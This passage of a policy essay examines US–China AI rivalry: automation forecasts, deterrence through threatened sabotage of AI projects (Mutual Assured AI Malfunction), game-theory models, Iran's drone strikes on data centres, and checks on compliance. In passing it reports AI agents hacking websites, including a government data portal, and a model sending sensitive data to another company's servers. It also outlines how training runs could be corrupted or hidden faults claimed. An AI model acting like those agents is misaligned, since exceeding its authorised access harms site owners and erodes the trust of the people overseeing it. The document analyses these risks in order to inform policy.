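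These forecasts have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the estimates for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, more than a year earlier, in Kokotajlo's case from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the estimates little. Before METR's report came out later, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

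The November forecast therefore relies on METR's estimate and shares its uncertainty, some of which comes from redacted evidence that outsiders cannot examine. The group used several methods besides its main model, and most pointed to the second half of 2027, with one pointing to mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they appear, because several extrapolate the same recent acceleration. The group has also overestimated the speed of progress before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the group's best-known scenario, a figure later raised to about 75 percent.

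Naam, who doubts forecasts of this kind, points out that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI also describes people as central to its research. But the gap between its heaviest users of agents and the rest is growing. In October, researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agent time a day at list prices, about ten times the median and more than double the month before.

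The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is thirteen years later than the AI Futures Project's date for AI researchers, but full automation is a much broader milestone.

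The date when agents take over AI research matters to the balance of power because the chip supply chain changes slowly. If it happens in 2027, the United States will have several times China's computing power, and China will not be able to make advanced lithography machines. American companies could then run far more automated researchers than Chinese ones, in addition to having better models. If it happens in 2040, the leader might be a different country, because China will have had more than a decade to build its own lithography machines and chip factories, and it already builds power stations much faster than the United States does.

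Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model's weights. A theft would close most of the technology gap at once, but not the hardware gap. When hundredfold gaps arose in Sytsma's simulations without self-reinforcing technology, the hardware loop accounted for nearly all of them. A country that stole every model could therefore still fall behind if it could not build enough data centres to use them.

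## How rivals respond

A state that falls behind in AI can copy the leader, steal from it, compete harder, negotiate, or attack the leader's AI projects before the gap grows too large to close. Its choice depends largely on how much and how suddenly it expects to lose.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller describes preventive attacks as actions that weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict, by armed force or related means such as cyberattacks. An attacker trying to slow a rival's AI could target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the people who build them.

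Suppose a lagging state sees a 30 percent chance that a rival's AI will cost it 100 units of wealth, security or independence. Its expected loss is 30. An attack that halves the chance saves 15, so if the attack costs 10, it looks worthwhile. If the loss would be only 20, the expected loss is 6 and the attack saves 3, far less than it costs. An attack pays when

fall in the chance of the loss × size of the loss > cost of the attack

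With these odds and this cost, the loss has to be above about 67.

Gradual gains rarely give a rival enough reason to attack. If one state's economy pulls ahead by 1 percent a year, the lagging state loses little by waiting another year, and it can use the time to copy the technology or build countermeasures. A sudden gain, such as the ability to find all of a rival's missiles, makes waiting dangerous because the loss would be much larger. Gradual gains can still add up, so a state could lose a great deal over a decade even though no single year's loss would justify an attack.

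Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe. A leader who believes the chance is 30 percent would attack even if it were really 3 percent, in which case the attack would save only 1.5. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a race to AGI between China and American firms. Participants' views of what the first mover would gain affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China.

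Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three approaches, and each changes a different part of the sum.

| Defender's approach | Effect in the example | Attack saves | Attack costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack cuts the chance from 30% to 15% | 15 | 10 |
| Protect (harden, hide or duplicate sites) | Attack cuts the chance only to 25% | 5 | 10 |
| Threaten retaliation | Expected punishment adds 10 to the cost | 15 | 20 |
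| Reassure | Rival puts the chance at 15%, and the attack halves it | 7.5 | 10 |

Each approach has a weakness. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can target whatever the defender leaves exposed. Some sabotage is so cheap that a saving of 5 would be enough to justify it. Retaliation requires identifying the saboteur. A victim that could do so only a quarter of the time would have to threaten a punishment of 40 to add 10 to the saboteur's expected cost. Reassurance depends on promises that the leader might break once it was strong enough.

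Mueller also points out that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, steal or copy the results, and expect to put them to better use. An attack would then damage the research that China hoped to copy.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the best-known proposal for managing these incentives, the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state raced to build it, rivals would fear that the state might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore threaten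 to sabotage the project, and the threat would discourage every state from trying.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical destruction of a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, the researchers want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build AI sites far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens in their data centres.

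Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but those countries could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the deterrence argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible saboteur. Delaney estimates the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold.

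| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence | 70% |
| China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States would back down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

These figures are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15 percent overall, and raising each by ten gives 39 percent.

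#### Whether rivals can see the threshold coming

The threat works only if China can tell when an American project has become dangerous. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American AI closely and thinks progress will probably be slow enough for them to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that models like today's can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see the progress and misjudge it. A country could also expand its data centres and training runs gradually, without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

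Delaney, drawing on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that vague limits can still deter. Russia, for example, holds back from flying more aggressively into NATO airspace even though it doesn't know exactly what would get an aircraft shot down. Delaney adds that a state can clarify its limits over time by starting with small cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate before escalating.

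Radar can show a government an intruding aircraft, but nothing similar shows what a company's agents are doing, so the comparison with airspace is weak. Companies' published reports can also mislead, as Anthropic's did about the pace of its research. A foreign government might therefore act too late or on a false alarm.

#### Whether sabotage would work

At recent growth rates, an attacker would have to destroy about 45 percent of American AI computing capacity to cause a six-month delay. A six-month halt in chip deliveries would cause the same shortfall.

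An attacker could achieve more with fewer resources by hitting the few sites that train the newest models, or the factories in Taiwan that make the chips. It could also corrupt a training run without damaging any hardware. Delaney notes that even a false claim to have planted hidden faults in a model might stop the United States from trusting it for military work. To defend against such attacks, developers could move training underground or spread it over many locations, though this would take time and money.

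*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, rejects the proposal more firmly, arguing that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. This seems right for a long delay to a whole national effort, but less convincing for a short delay to one project. A short delay might be all that China needed, since the Institute for Progress estimates that the American lead in models is only about six and a half months.

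#### Whether the two sides could avoid escalation

States already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian data centres would be new, and Delaney expects China to fear fierce retaliation. This fear could reverse the result of the earlier example. If the attack carried even a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000, its expected loss would double from 10 to 20, more than the 15 it would save.

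Delaney thinks American voters would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China might offer to slow its own AI in return. But hawks in Washington might see backing down as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

Some of the measures that would make MAIM safer have a serious drawback. Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes stopping short of the strongest computer security, so that rivals can watch projects and sabotage them quietly. Weaker security would also let a rival steal the model. American companies are unlikely to accept that, but without some openness of this kind MAIM loses much of its stability.

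### Sabotage as a game

The two governments might end up sabotaging each other even if neither wants to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The payoffs below are invented to show how the game works, with the American payoff first.

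| | China leaves American AI alone | China sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| United States leaves Chinese AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China leaves American AI alone, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both held back. Root likewise finds that cooperation would bring the most growth but that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

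Repeated play often makes cooperation easier. In the table, a state that sabotages gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in every later round if its rival retaliates. But Root found that repeated play, "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, and the option of a pre-emptive strike each made competition worse. The effect of wonder weapons is the easiest to understand, because a state that could win outright in one round would not have to worry about retaliation in the next.

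Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once racing creates risks that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control. Suppose each state that chooses sabotage also lowers both states' payoffs by 2, for example because damaged models misbehave or hurried developers skip safety tests.

| | China leaves American AI alone | China sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| United States leaves Chinese AI alone | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
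| United States sabotages it | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

Restraint is now better whatever the other side does, and in this example that holds for any shared loss above 1. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, similarly makes the choice depend on how each side thinks the gains from being first compare with the risks. If so, evidence about AI accidents could encourage cooperation as much as diplomacy does, provided both governments believe it.

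### Iran's strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone hit a third data centre, in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. A month later, according to Clancy and Naugle, Iran warned that it considered Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia military targets, along with arms makers such as Boeing. It then threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, but did not carry out the threat.

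The strikes confirm that data centres are hard to protect from cheap weapons. If an attacker sent 100 drones at an assumed $50,000 each, the attack would cost $5 million, one six-thousandth of the price of the Stargate site. If the defenders stopped 91 percent, the rate Ukraine reports for Russia's slower drones, nine would get through. Nine drones would not destroy a site that large, but they could shut much of it down by damaging its power supply or cooling.

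Iran's attack on nearby commercial sites is weak evidence of whether China would strike the United States, or the reverse. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether to start one. Neither Iran nor the countries it hit have nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that the attack slowed American AI development. A Chinese attack would also be far more dangerous because of the distance. Drones cannot easily cross the Pacific, so China would probably have to use long-range missiles, and American commanders might not know whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead until it landed.

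The evidence is more relevant to American-owned data centres abroad. If electricity shortages push more companies to build them in the Gulf or South-East Asia, more of America's computing will be within range of states that would not dare to attack one in Virginia.

### Racing or riding it out

A leading state could speed up to shorten the period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that the greatest danger is that this uncertainty lasts a long time, and that a faster and more open race could end it sooner and give both sides a clearer view of the risks. In another chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies that racing is itself the danger, because companies and governments cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead.

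Brundage's argument is stronger under present conditions. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a state in a close race has strong reasons to hide its progress. Racing also makes an attack more attractive. If racing raised a rival's estimate of the chance of the 100-unit loss from 30 to 50 percent, an attack that halved that chance would reduce the expected loss by 25 units instead of 15. The rival would have time to respond unless a lead opened very quickly.

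In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry able to survive attacks and develop defences against its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The idea draws on the Cold War, when forces that could survive a first strike gave both sides less reason to attack. If AI work were spread equally over ten sites, for instance, losing one site would remove only a tenth of capacity.

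Unlike MAIM, which needs both countries' AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, the rideout strategy tries to protect them. Hardening these projects could look aggressive to a rival that had counted on sabotage as its last resort. It would look less aggressive if the rival could also protect itself. If China were confident it could withstand American AI-enabled weapons, it would expect to lose less from an American lead. Rideout therefore works best if both sides adopt it.

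Resilience also helps countries in peacetime. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in coping with ordinary AI accidents could compound into a decisive one. If accidents cut one country's annual growth by one percentage point and its rival's by half a point, the rival's economy would gain about 10 percent relative to the first country's over 20 years.

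Protection helps a state more against sudden shocks than against slow decline, because surviving an attack does not stop a rival's self-reinforcing lead from growing. In Sytsma's simulations, even strong denial by the follower usually failed against self-reinforcing technology, which suggests that a follower could survive every crisis and still fall far behind.

### What the United States and China have agreed

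In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington was proposing a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed out-of-control agents and the risk that criminals or terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that Bessent pointed to a case in which Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic's servers. Bessent thought the case had made China's leaders more aware of the risks of their own models. Beijing also worries that Western AI could weaken the Communist Party's hold at home.

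President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump ruled out slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". That lead is two to three times the Institute for Progress estimate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks such confidence gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. It could also alarm Chinese leaders if they believe him.

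A channel between rival governments would be most useful when it is unclear whether an agent's behaviour was an accident. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that a similar incident was not a deliberate attack. An attacker would also claim it was an accident, so the government responsible for the agent would need to share evidence, such as the agent's instructions and its record of actions, even though this might reveal secrets.

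In mid-November the United States and China had still not publicly defined an "incident" or said who would answer the calls. The history of their military hotline is not encouraging. China suspended it in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited after the two countries agreed in November 2023 to revive it. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November but gave no details of any agreements.

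Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American limits on rented computing. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That would go further than a hotline, but the report is weak evidence for such a major agreement, and neither government appears to have published any such rules.

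The chip dispute remains unresolved. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Proposals to slow down together

People inside the AI industry have pressed for something stronger. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

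In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed American legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

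An American law would not bind Chinese companies. If they kept their pace, two or three such waits would use up a lead of six and a half months. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy while the Americans waited. An American company might also use the time to fix problems that would have delayed it later. Still, a government that fears losing its lead will find a slowdown much easier to accept if its rival also slows down.

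Britain wants a broader agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot force members to comply. Incident disclosure is probably the most achievable part of the compact, since Washington and Beijing have already agreed to talk about incidents.

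### Checking compliance

Each side will hesitate to slow down if it cannot tell whether the other has. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear programme's distinctive facilities, but civilian and military AI often use the same chips, buildings and models. To check that a data centre was not doing military work, an inspector would have to see commercial and military secrets.

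One proposed solution is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to carry watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow special safety procedures. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets. This would avoid the need to inspect everything, but a government could still use a civilian model for military work. For example, Claude served ordinary customers while it was also part of the Maven system in the Iran war.

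Different promises would need different checks.

| Promise | What a rival could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Report AI incidents | Whether the reports match intrusions the rival detected itself | Stay silent about anything the rival missed |
| Limit total computing | Chip sales, satellite images, electricity use | Smuggle chips or hide small sites |
| Wait before using a new model in research | Little from outside; inspectors would need access to company records | Use the model secretly |
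| Keep military AI separate | Markings and special hardware | Use unmarked civilian models |

Limits on computing are the easiest of the last three to verify, because large data centres need a lot of power. At Huawei's Horinger site, each H100-equivalent uses about 2.1 kilowatts, so a similar site drawing 100 megawatts would hold about 48,000 of them. Newer chips would get more computing from the same power, so this is only a rough check. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking chip inventories and adding features that report a chip's location, though their aim is to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. Without such tracking, a system can miss large numbers of chips, such as the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025.

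Checking a limit on total computing would reveal little about how the computers were used. A research project as large as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. Evaluators inside companies could catch more, as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic suggest. But METR, an American group examining an American company, still could not publish most of its best evidence. Chinese inspectors would presumably see less, so Beijing and Washington would each have to rely largely on the word of the other country's evaluators.
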